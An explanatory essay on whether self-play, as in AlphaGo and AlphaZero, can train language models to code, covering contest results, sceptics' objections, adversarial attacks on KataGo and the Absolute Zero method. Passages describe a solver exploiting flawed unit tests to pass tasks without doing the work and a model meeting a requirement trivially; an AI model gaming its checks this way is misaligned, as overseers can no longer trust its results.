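Programming contest problems are unusually easy to judge automatically. The organisers specify exactly what input a program will receive, what it must output and how long it may run. They then accept or reject each submission by running it on hidden tests.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a system built around human ideas about how to win programming contests with a newer model that relied on more training. The first system, o1-ioi, entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), an annual contest for secondary-school students. OpenAI built it from its o1 model, with extra reinforcement learning on programming. For each part of a problem, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate programs, ran them on model-written test inputs, and grouped those whose outputs agreed. It then used hand-designed rules to rank the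 groups and choose what to submit.

Under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, around the middle of the human field. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have scored 362, just enough for a gold medal. An early version of the next model, o3, scored about 396 on the same problems within the 50-submission limit, without o1-ioi's hand-designed rules. OpenAI still generated about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had done the most reasoning.

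The ratings on Codeforces, a website that hosts regular contests, separate the contributions a little better:

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 |
| o1-ioi, with extra training on programming | 1,807 |
| o1-ioi, with hand-designed selection as well | 2,214 |
| o3, early version, without hand-designed selection | 2,724 |

The hand-designed selection added about 400 points to o1-ioi's score, and o3 then scored another 500 points higher. OpenAI also observed o3 checking its own work in a way nobody had programmed it to do. On some problems, it wrote a simple but slow solution and compared the output with that of its faster one. Optimists see this as repeating the step from AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero, in which a program learned for itself what its designers had previously built in.

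The comparison has the same weakness as the AlphaGo Lee match because the winner, o3, was a newer system, and OpenAI did not publish enough about o3's training to show how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Its rating of 2,724 put it above about 99.8% of rated Codeforces users, but the best people have ratings above 3,500.

A stronger result followed in September 2025 at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where teams of three university students have five hours to solve a set of problems. OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems under the same time limit, while the best human team solved 11. OpenAI said it had used general-purpose models and had not trained any of them specifically for the contest. GPT-5, which was already on sale, solved 11 problems, and an experimental model solved the hardest on its ninth submission. Google DeepMind's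 Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10.

These systems are not known to have used self-play. OpenAI says it trained them with reinforcement learning, but has not said that o3 or the ICPC models wrote their own training problems or competed with copies of themselves. The contest results are good evidence that training against automatic checks can take a language model past very strong human programmers on short, exactly specified problems, but they don't show what happens when the model must also write the problems. If anything, they suggest that models could pass human level at coding without self-play. Self-play would then matter mainly for how long the improvement can continue.

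### What developers have disclosed in 2026

Developers have published little about whether they use self-play to train the coding models they release. The most detailed public account from a large company is still Self-play SWE-RL, a 2026 conference paper co-written by several Meta employees. It describes a research experiment that used self-play to train an intermediate version of Meta's Code World Model. For comparison, Wei and colleagues also trained that version on bug reports and tests that people had written or selected, as Meta had done at the same stage of training Code World Model itself.

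On 5 October 2026, Reflection announced its first model, Beam, which is designed for coding and agent tasks and whose parameters the company intends to publish. CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models* reports the company's claim that Beam is competitive with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, Reflection reports scores of 44.4 for Beam, 44.0 for GLM-5.2 and 74.2 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another Chinese model. Nineteen months after its founding statement, Reflection has a capable coding model but has not yet built the superintelligent one that was to be its first step.

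According to Mynavi News' *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (2026), Reflection first trained its open-weight model Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens of web pages, public data and licensed material. It then ran reinforcement learning on 10,500 Nvidia chips for four weeks. In that stage, Beam made more than 100 million attempts at tasks in about a million training environments, covering coding, science and the use of software tools. That is more than twice the 44 million games of chess AlphaZero played, but Beam averaged only about 100 attempts per environment, while AlphaZero played all of those games under one set of rules.

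Reflection says performance kept rising with more reinforcement learning, with no sign of a plateau in the range it tested. Optimists predict this kind of result, but nobody outside the company has verified it, and it does not show where the gains will stop. Press reports of the launch describe very large-scale reinforcement learning but do not mention self-play or who wrote the million environments. Business Standard's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils open AI model to rival Chinese models* reports that the company plans to release more technical details later in October.

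## The case that code lacks what made Go work

Sceptics generally accept that self-play worked in Go and that a computer can check a lot of code. They doubt the unstated premise that self-play worked in Go because a computer could judge the result, or that code shares the other features that made it work. They disagree about which missing feature matters most, and some of their objections apply only to certain kinds of self-play.

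### A target that exists only in some games

Noam Brown built some of the first programs to beat top professionals at poker and now works on reasoning models at OpenAI. In a June 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he says that language models, like AlphaGo, first learned from human data and then began using much more computation on each answer. That makes self-play look like the next step, and he says many people think it may be the last one needed for superintelligence.

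Brown's objection is that Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Self-play in such games converges on a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, and in Go or chess that is clearly what a player wants. It is less clear in poker, where an unbeatable strategy wins less from a weak player than a strategy that exploits that player's mistakes. In Diplomacy, a seven-player negotiation game, Brown first looked for the same kind of strategy and found that it didn't work well, because players must cooperate and therefore adapt to each other.

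Programming has no built-in opponent, so self-play requires someone to design a game. Brown considers the obvious one for mathematics, in which one model sets problems, another tries to solve them, and the setter wins whenever the solver fails. This is a two-player zero-sum game, but the setter can win with problems that teach the solver little of use. For example, it could ask for the product of two 30-digit numbers, which is very hard for a language model to compute.

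Code allows an even more extreme version. Suppose the setter picks a long random password, runs it through a cryptographic hash function (easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse), and asks the solver for an input that gives the same output. The setter wins every round and the solver learns nothing, even though the game has an opponent and a computer can check any answer instantly and without error.

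The designers could instead reward the setter for problems that the solver gets right about half the time. That would rule out the hash puzzle, but the setter could still choose multiplication and shorten the numbers until the solver reached that rate. A target solve rate controls how hard the problems are, but not whether they are worth solving. This question doesn't arise in Go, because anything that helps a player win is worth learning.

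Brown doesn't think this rules out self-play. He says it won't be as easy elsewhere, but he doesn't reject the analogy with AlphaGo. When the interviewer asks what the new objective should be, he replies that a lot of people are thinking about it. He hopes that billions of AIs could cooperate and compete over a long period and build up knowledge as human civilisation has.

### When nobody wins

Every game of Go has a winner whose moves can be reinforced, but when one model sets a programming task and another fails to solve it, there may be nothing to reinforce in either model. The solver may have made a mistake, the task may be impossible, or it may be just beyond the solver's current ability, which is the kind of task the setter should produce.

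Suppose the sorting function may only compare two items at a time. The setter asks for a program that sorts any list of 1,000 items with at most 9,000 comparisons. Merge sort, a standard method, needs at most 8,977. With a limit of 8,000, the task is impossible, because there are so many possible orderings that any program needs at least 8,530 comparisons for some lists. A model that knows only bubble sort, a simple method that can take 499,500 comparisons, fails both tasks in the same way, so the test results don't show that the setter should be rewarded for the first and penalized for the second.

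The programmer could be allowed to answer with a program or a proof that none exists, but few requests for software are exact enough for anyone to prove them impossible. Another solution is to create only tasks with a known answer. Wei and colleagues have a model plant a bug in working software, so a repair must exist. This removes the impossible tasks, but it doesn't guarantee that the bugs are worth learning to fix.

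It is also hard to assign credit within a single attempt. Sutskever says in his interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025), that a reasoning model may take thousands of steps before it gets a single score for all of them. The introduction to Jang's interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, says an attempt is over 100,000 tokens long. The training algorithm has to determine which of those tokens mattered without the move-by-move targets that AlphaGo Zero got from its search.

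Sutskever expects value functions to partly solve the problem by estimating how well an attempt is going, as AlphaGo Zero's network did for a game. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, and a model could similarly learn that it had spent a thousand steps on an unpromising idea. Patel replies that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, suggested in its paper on the R1 model that such estimates may be hard to learn because there are so many possible lines of reasoning. Sutskever considers this too pessimistic. He also thinks a model could learn everything without a value function, in which case the difficulty Patel raises would only make learning slower.

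### A judge that the learner can fool

These objections would all stand even if the tests were perfect. *Propose, Solve, Verify* objects that self-play depends on reliably judging the solver's work, and code usually has only unit tests for that. The paper points out that with a flawed verifier, the solver learns to exploit the flaw, and the curriculum also goes wrong because the setter uses the solver's results to decide what to ask next.

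For example, a solver may find a trick that passes the tests for a whole family of tasks without doing the work. Its solve rate on those tasks rises to 100%, so the setter treats them as too easy and moves on to harder ones, even though the solver never learned to do them. Go doesn't have this problem, because a player who finds an unexpected way to win under the rules has still won. *Propose, Solve, Verify* therefore describes self-play for code as an open problem and proposes replacing tests with machine-checked proofs. Even good verification might not be enough. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that self-play often plateaus because the data a model adds contains nothing more to learn.

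### Narrow skills and human data

Sutskever has become much more cautious about self-play since his 2017 email. He told Patel that self-play had interested him because it could create models from computing power alone, which would matter a great deal if data is the ultimate bottleneck. But he now calls the older kind of self-play, in which agents compete, "too narrow". He thinks it is good only for developing skills such as negotiation, conflict and strategy.

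This objection is stronger against Sutskever's own 2017 proposal than against the current ones for code, because a model that plants bugs and repairs them is at least practising programming. His more general concern is that a model can become excellent at what it practises without becoming good at anything else. He compares a student who spends 10,000 hours on competitive programming with one who spends 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel agree that the second will probably have the better career.

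Sutskever thinks current models resemble the first student, because companies train them on every contest problem they can find and then on variations of those problems. He suggests this may help explain why models can score so well on tests and still fail at ordinary work. A model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. If he is right, programming contest results are weak evidence of how well models can handle software in general. But the analogy doesn't prove that he is right, and his examples of bad debugging come from models available in 2025.

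Sutskever thinks self-play is now used in other forms. He mentions debate, in which models argue against each other, and prover-verifier training, in which one model produces solutions and another learns to check them. A language model can also act as a judge with an incentive to find mistakes in another model's work. For code, such a critic could look for errors that a fixed set of tests misses, though the critic can also be wrong. Sutskever also expects competition to encourage variety. An agent that sees others trying one approach has a reason to try something different, whereas models trained on the same internet text tend to be very similar.

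Brown himself has doubts about training without human data. In a later interview, The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, he says that learning from scratch was the dominant approach in reinforcement learning from 2017 to 2021 because of AlphaZero. He says it "didn't work out very well" in StarCraft, probably because a player has so many possible actions. He thinks a big enough network, trained for long enough, could in principle manage without human data, but that starting from internet text has proved far more practical. This counts against Silver's plan to build a system with no pre-training, but not against the coding proposals that start from a language model.

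### Software as StarCraft

Piotr Migdał also uses StarCraft II, but for a different argument, in *AI for coding is still playing Go, not StarCraft*. Unlike Go, the game has hundreds of units moving across a continuous map, rules too complicated to run without the developer's own game engine, and a "fog of war" that hides whatever a player's scouts cannot see. Migdał thinks a software engineer's day is more like StarCraft than Go, because the hard parts are often mismatched library versions, outdated documentation and failures with no obvious cause.

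His main example of hidden information is an outage. When an online service stops responding, the cause could be an overloaded server, a fault at the cloud provider, or many other things. Engineers can't see the cause directly, so they have to infer it from logs and measurements. A test environment for this work would need at least several connected services, a database and realistic traffic.

Migdał agrees with the optimists about small problems. He sees a "virtuous cycle" there because language models can both write and solve programming exercises that a computer can check. AI also did eventually reach Grandmaster level in StarCraft II, with AlphaStar in 2019, three years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Complicated rules and hidden information may therefore delay progress without preventing it.

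The comparison with StarCraft also understates how hard it can be to judge a diagnosis in software. The StarCraft engine tracks the entire state of the game, including what the players can't see, and determines the winner. Whoever plants a fault in a test environment knows what caused the outage, so they can judge a diagnosis of it. In a real outage, a restart may restore the service without anyone learning what was wrong.

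One part of Migdał's case, his 2025 claim that AI tools were of limited use in large codebases, is now dated. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* claims that AI can often complete very large software engineering (SWE) tasks when the results are easy to check. But it estimates that the tasks AI can complete with high reliability, such as 90% of the time, are much shorter.

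### How much of coding can be made like Go

The optimists' best evidence comes from exactly specified contest problems, while the sceptics' best examples involve work that is hard to specify or check. Both fit the middle view that the precedent from games holds for coding problems that people have made closed and exactly checkable, and weakens as tasks become more open or harder to check.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has given a useful version of it, which Willison (2025) quotes. Karpathy thinks the best predictor of what AI will do well is whether a computer can verify the result, because this determines how much the AI can "practice". Practice requires an environment that can start over, allows many attempts, and rewards each attempt automatically. Applied to four programming jobs, his conditions might look like this:

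| Job | Can it start over? | Are many attempts practical? | Is there an automatic reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a sorting function | Yes | Yes, each takes a fraction of a second | Yes, though the tests may miss errors |
| Fix a bug in a project with tests | Yes, by restoring the files | Usually, but each takes longer | Only for behaviour that the tests cover |
| Diagnose an outage | Only in a simulated system | Only in a simulated system | Yes, if someone planted the fault |
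| Make an app pleasant to use | Only partly, since users remember earlier versions | No, people have to try each version | Only indirect signs, such as how often people return |

ARC Prize (2025), a foundation that runs tests of AI reasoning, similarly argues that existing methods can reliably automate a type of task if the model already knows enough about the subject and the task gives feedback that a computer can verify. AlphaZero needed no prior knowledge of chess beyond the rules, because it could learn the rest by playing. ARC Prize adds that collecting the knowledge and building the verifiers is expensive, specialised work. Specifying the rules of Go took DeepMind very little work, but each new type of software task may need its own environment and checks.

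*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* points out that when a model sets its own tasks in open-ended work, such as proposing scientific hypotheses, it is unclear what a good task would be and how to judge the answer.

Brown thinks people overstate the importance of verification. He points to Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports. He considers it very good, although it has no easily verifiable measure of success. His example shows that a model can do such work well, but not that it could have learned to do so by self-play.

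Better models may also make more tasks checkable. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes asking 12 models from a three-year period to reproduce the same piece of research. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that an automatic check would have had nothing to grade, so the task would have looked uncheckable. Judging the results only as useful or useless also made steady progress look like a sudden jump. Better models don't solve the problem, though, where people disagree about what a good result is.

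### The questions in dispute

Most of the disagreement comes down to five questions that evidence could answer:

1. How far did self-play get in games? If it produced players that nobody can beat, and also worked with hidden information or more than two players, the precedent is stronger than Brown suggests.
2. When a model writes its own tasks, does it keep getting better at tasks that people set, or does it plateau after a few rounds? Zhao and colleagues expect the loop to continue indefinitely, whereas Brown thinks it could easily drift toward tasks that are hard and useless.
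3. How often do tests accept wrong programs, and does this happen more often as a model trains against them? A low and stable rate would make tests a reasonable substitute for the rules of a game.
4. Does practice on one kind of programming improve a model's work on other kinds, including large projects it has never seen? Reflection's plan depends on even wider transfer, and Sutskever's two students are a reason to doubt it.
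5. For the same amount of computing, does searching among partial programs find better solutions than making many separate attempts, and does training on the results improve the model's first attempt? In Go, search did both.

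## How far self-play went in the games themselves

In theory, a program that nobody can beat is possible in a two-player zero-sum game, but AlphaZero's victories don't show that self-play can produce one. Researchers have since tested self-play programs more harshly by comparing them with perfect play and by training other programs solely to defeat them.

### What theory promises

Every finite two-player zero-sum game has an *equilibrium strategy*, which no opponent can beat on average if the players play each side equally often. In rock-paper-scissors, the strategy is to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability, which makes the expected score even whatever the opponent does. Nothing is hidden in Go, so an equilibrium strategy there needs no randomness and amounts to perfect play.

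*Exploitability* measures how far a strategy falls short of this. It is the average amount by which the best possible opponent would beat it. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent who always plays paper wins every game. The random mixture has an exploitability of 0.

A program that trains only against its latest version may never learn to play well. Suppose version 1 always plays rock. Version 2 learns the best reply, which is to always play paper. Version 3 then learns to always play scissors, and version 4 learns to always play rock. Each version beats the one before it in every game, so a developer who checked only that would see steady progress, even though version 4 plays exactly like version 1.

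In 1951 George W. Brown proposed a remedy called fictitious play, in which each new version learns the best reply to the average of all earlier versions. The strategy that improves is this average, which amounts to picking one of the versions at random and playing its move. Starting from rock, and repeating the last move whenever two replies are equally good, the average develops like this:

| Versions so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
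|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.30 |
| 46 | 22% | 33% | 46% | 0.13 |
| 109 | 26% | 33% | 41% | 0.08 |

The individual versions still cycle through the moves, but each one changes the average less than the one before, and the average approaches playing each move a third of the time.

Idealised forms of self-play like this one provably converge on an equilibrium. But the proof assumes that each new version is the best possible reply to the earlier ones, which no neural network can guarantee in Go. AlphaZero also didn't average over its past versions, since its latest network played both sides. So the theorem doesn't explain why AlphaZero improved so steadily.

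### Why StarCraft needed more than Go

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation by comparing a game to a spinning top whose height represents skill. The top's width at each height represents how many strategies of that strength beat one another in cycles. It is wide in the middle, where players have many different styles, each with its own weaknesses. It narrows toward perfect play because the strongest players have few weaknesses to exploit.

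"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies, but the strategies are very artificial. Each player uses its early stones to spell out an identification number, reads the opponent's number, and looks up in a table which of them is supposed to lose. That player then loses on purpose. Nobody plays Go like this, so the proof doesn't show that learning programs get caught in such cycles.

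In experiments closer to real training, Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 players of varying strength for each of several small games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a 3×3 board. They then simulated learning with a population of players, repeatedly replacing the oldest with one that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled through the same players, but above a critical size, nearly all the runs reached the best player.

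Tree search or imitation of human experts can start a program near the narrow part of the spinning top, where it has fewer cycles to get through. This could be why AlphaZero needed only itself as an opponent, although Czarnecki and colleagues present this account of past systems as an intuition rather than a proof.

DeepMind's StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, did not use tree search. It first learned to imitate human games and then trained in a league. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes the league's three kinds of agent. Main agents learned to beat every agent in the league, including themselves, and the league used win rates to decide how often they met each opponent. Main exploiters trained only to beat the main agents, and league exploiters looked for weaknesses across the whole league. An exploiter could succeed with a single trick that would fail against most players, but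 the main agent then had to learn to stop it. DeepMind periodically reset the exploiters to the version that imitated human play, which kept their strategies varied.

*AI and Wargaming* (2020) reports that AlphaStar's training league ran for 14 days with 16 TPUs per agent, and each agent experienced up to 200 years of play. AlphaStar finished above 99.8% of ranked human players. It reached that level only when training started from human games, so it is a precedent for coding models that start from human code, not for models that learn from the rules alone.

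The league was also hard to run. When another team rebuilt it for *TStarBot-X* (2020), one training period for the exploiters took more than ten days at the original settings. Shorter periods could fill the league with strong exploiters that all used similar strategies, and the main agent's evaluations then changed abruptly.

Later work suggests that some strategy games of this kind don't need a league. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for an online strategy game in which players also can't see most of what their opponents do. In a conference abstract with the same title, Straka and Schmid say they dropped both the imitation of human games and the population of opponents. Training took seven days on four graphics processors. The agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and ranked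 first in all ten weekly standings of a two-month run on the public ladder. However, Generals.io is a much simpler game than StarCraft II, and the two players still won 26% and 36% of their games against the agent.

### How a weak player beat KataGo

KataGo learns Go by much the same method as AlphaZero and is far stronger than human professionals in ordinary games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo.

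The adversary also learned the way AlphaZero did, but it played against a frozen copy of KataGo and trained only on its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because the adversary's network started from random weights, it first faced an early version of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, it moved on to a later version or one that searched more.

The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. It left a few stones inside KataGo's territory, got KataGo to pass too early, and then passed too, which ended the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, KataGo got no points for territory that still had the adversary's stones in it, even if those stones were dead. This worked only when KataGo used little or no search, and Wang and colleagues stopped it by forbidding KataGo to pass while the result could still change.

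Repeating the attack against this patched version of KataGo produced a more serious one. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in the shape of a ring, then captures the whole group. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically gives itself a more than 99% chance of winning. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. More search helps KataGo, but not enough:

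| Positions KataGo searches per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 |

Searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move, even on a very good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

Human amateurs can beat the adversary but would have no chance against KataGo, which loses to the adversary. The three therefore form a rock-paper-scissors cycle at a level of skill where Czarnecki and colleagues expected cycles to be rare. This shows that a program can be superhuman and still very exploitable. It doesn't refute the spinning top, because KataGo may still be well below perfect play. A perfect player would at least break even against any opponent over both colours, whereas KataGo won fewer than 3% of its games against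 the adversary when searching 4,096 positions per move.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who co-wrote the paper, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the attack on Go programs including Leela Zero and FineArt.

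### Three attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it on the positions it misjudged, by starting 0.08% of its self-play games with the attack already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after further training against the updated KataGo, the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, using a slightly different version of the same attack.

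Tseng, McLean and colleagues (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024) tested this defence on later networks and added two of their own. In one, they alternately trained the adversary to beat KataGo and KataGo to beat the adversary, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's usual type of network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the usual network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, which might fail on large rings.

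New adversaries beat all three defended programs:

| Defence | Positions searched per move by the defended program | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on hand-made positions, December 2023 network | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on hand-made positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
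| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% result came from a different trick. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The other four adversaries all used rings. To a person, these rings look like minor variations of the same attack and are about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's networks didn't generalise reliably from one to another.

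The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games against the program that had gone through nine rounds, at 512 positions per move, won only 4% at 4,096. A known attack is relatively easy to defend against, so Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large and varied enough collection of attacks might make a Go program secure.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause. AlphaZero's games were informative because its opponent was exactly as strong, but such an opponent also has the same blind spots. If a network misjudges rings, neither side is likely to set a trap with one, so training doesn't correct the mistake. The vision transformer result makes the type of network a less likely cause, though the problem could also lie in deep learning more generally. Tseng and colleagues suggest trying populations of opponents or methods designed to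 approach an equilibrium, but they didn't test either. The same risk would arise if one model both wrote programming tasks and solved them.

### Strength and computing power in Hex

KataGo's losses show that a Go program can be far from perfect play, but nobody can measure exactly how far on a full-sized board. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the distance from perfect play in a simpler game, Hex, on small boards. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. An existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

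Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes with AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had them play one another, 1,024 games per pairing. He then matched the strongest snapshots against MoHex, which plays perfectly on these boards. He set MoHex's rating at zero Elo, so every other rating shows the distance from perfect play.

On every board, playing strength followed the same S-shaped curve as training compute increased. Networks trained with very little compute played no better than random. Past a certain point, each tenfold increase in compute added about 500 Elo points, so a program with twice its opponent's training compute won roughly two thirds of their games. The curve then flattened at zero Elo, the rating of perfect play. On the 9×9 board, reaching perfect play took a little under three hours on one graphics card.

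The computing needed for perfect play grew about sevenfold with each step up in board size. If that rate continued to 19×19, the size of a Go board, perfect Hex would need $7^{10}$, or about 280 million, times as much computing as on 9×9. The three hours needed on one card for 9×9 would become nearly 100,000 years. This extrapolation goes far beyond the sizes that Jones tested, and Go is a different game, but it shows how self-play can keep improving predictably for a very long time without getting close to perfect play.

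*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar results for the board games Connect Four and Pentago, so the steady rise isn't unique to Hex. Jones found no sudden jumps as he increased either the compute or the board size. He also found that a program trained with ten times as much compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search during a game.

These results support the optimists' view that more computing power reliably produces stronger play, as long as the game is still hard enough. Each step up in board size adds 500 Elo points between random and perfect play, but Jones had to choose the sizes himself. Similarly, a coding model would need a continuing supply of harder tasks to improve indefinitely.

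### Self-play reaches Stratego

Self-play has also succeeded in Stratego, where it had failed for years. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and usually learns what an opposing piece is only when one of their own fights it. Google DeepMind (2022) explained that AlphaZero's methods don't transfer easily to Stratego, because players must act on incomplete information and can bluff. Methods from poker don't transfer easily either, because a game of Stratego often lasts hundreds of moves.

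DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, used a form of self-play designed to approach an equilibrium, and reached the top three on the online platform Gravon in 2022. In *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) announced Ataraxos, a program they built for a few thousand dollars and called "vastly superhuman". *Nature* published the work in its issue of 1 October 2026.

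Ataraxos played its main match in July 2025, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*. Against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time Stratego world champion, it won 15 of the 20 games, drew four and lost one. The match lasted three weeks, so Niemeijer had time between games to look for weaknesses. Press reports differ slightly on Ataraxos's record against challengers at that year's world championship, but both give it at least 38 wins and at most two losses.

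One complete training run of Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, according to Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026). It used 16 Nvidia H100 processors for a week and four more for four days. The cost excludes the work of developing the method. The researchers estimate that repeating DeepNash's training would cost $3 million to $4.5 million.

InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026) reports that Ataraxos played 163 million games against itself, about one thirty-fourth as many as DeepNash. To reduce the risk of cycling, the researchers made large changes to Ataraxos's strategy early in training and smaller ones later, much as each new version in fictitious play changes the average less than the last. They also pushed Ataraxos to vary its setups and moves, since a predictable player is easy to exploit in Stratego.

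During a game, a second network estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces might be from how those pieces have moved. Ataraxos uses these estimates to generate plausible versions of the board, then searches ahead from them before choosing a move. Self-play and search can therefore work together even when a program can't see the whole position, which weakens the argument that hidden information puts software beyond the reach of these methods.

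Ataraxos's record doesn't rule out a weakness like KataGo's. Go players had used KataGo for about three years before Wang and colleagues found the ring attack by training a program on a very large number of games against KataGo. A 20-game match is a much weaker test, even against a champion with time to prepare.

Self-play has also had some success outside two-player zero-sum games. InternetUA reports that the Ataraxos researchers used the same approach to master Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and to beat the best programs at the Chinese card game dou dizhu. Progress has been more limited in the negotiation game Diplomacy. Meta's program Cicero reached the top 10% of players in an online league, but Clubic notes that its creator still described it as human-level.

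## Whether a model that writes tasks can replace an opponent

Unlike the games in the last section, writing a payroll program involves no opponent, and the task doesn't get harder as the programmer improves. Researchers who want self-play for code therefore use the two roles that Brown described, a setter (or *proposer*) and a *solver*, and often one language model fills both roles. The proposer is supposed to keep the tasks at the right difficulty for the solver, as an equally strong opponent did for AlphaZero.

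### Three puzzles from one program

In Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues make every task from a short Python program, an input, and the output that the program returns. The faulty sorting function from earlier, which removes duplicates before it sorts, can serve as an example. Given [2, 2, 1], it returns [1, 2]. Hiding one of the three parts gives a puzzle:

| Task type | What the solver sees | What it must supply | When the answer counts |
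|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the input [2, 2, 1] | The output | It equals [1, 2] |
| Abduction | The program and the output [1, 2] | An input | The program turns it into [1, 2], so [2, 1] would also do |
| Induction | Half of a set of input-output pairs, and a short hint | A program | It gives the right output for every pair, including the hidden half |

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a program and an input. For induction, it takes a program from an earlier task and writes new inputs and a hint. Python always supplies the outputs, so the proposer does not have to produce the answers to the tasks it writes.

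Python also filters the proposals. Each program must run without an error, return something, avoid a list of packages that could damage the computer, and give the same output twice in a row. Valid tasks go into a store. When the proposer writes its next task, it gets a few examples from the store and an instruction to produce something different. The store began with a single program that returns its input unchanged. The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage of training, since the language model had already learned from an enormous amount of human code.

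The sorting function is faulty only because somebody wanted to keep the duplicates. It still works for these puzzles, because the correct answer is whatever Python returns. This makes the verifier practically exact for deduction and abduction. It also lets Absolute Zero mostly avoid the hard part of judging ordinary software, which is deciding whether a program does what somebody wanted. Only induction resembles writing a program that somebody requested, and the result is again checked against a finite set of examples.

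### What the proposer earns

The solver's basic reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The proposer's reward depends on the solve rate $s$:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1,\\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the solver attempts each task eight times. A task it solves four times earns the proposer 1/2, and a task it solves once earns 7/8. A task it never solves earns nothing, so one fewer success can take the reward from its highest value to zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, the proposer's average reward is $1 - q - (1-q)^8$, which is largest when the solver succeeds about a quarter of the time ($q \approx 0.26$).

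The proposer's and solver's rewards are close to those of a two-player zero-sum game. Ignoring extra penalties for wrong and badly formatted answers, the solver gets an average reward of $s$ and the proposer gets $1-s$. These add up to 1 unless the solver never solves the task, in which case both get 0. This exception rules out impossible tasks, but it doesn't ensure that the remaining ones are worth solving.

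Brown's objection therefore applies here too. A program that puts a number through thirty rounds of arithmetic would earn the proposer a good reward if the solver occasionally completed them all without a mistake, but it would mostly teach the solver to do long calculations.

In the slides for their position paper, Liu and colleagues write that self-play with language models isn't a zero-sum game, has no equilibrium, and is more like an automatic curriculum. The theorem that idealised self-play converges on an unbeatable strategy is therefore no reason to expect that self-play with language models will produce an excellent programmer.

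Zhao and colleagues tried to make tasks harder by requiring each new program $f$ to use an older program $g$. The model often wrote an $f$ that simply returned the result of $g$. This met the requirement without adding any difficulty, and they dropped the idea.

### What Absolute Zero gained

Zhao and colleagues trained several sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and tested them on three coding benchmarks and six in mathematics. People had written all of these problems, and none of them were in the self-play training. The sizes are in billions of parameters:

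| Model size | Coding average, before and after | Mathematics average, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
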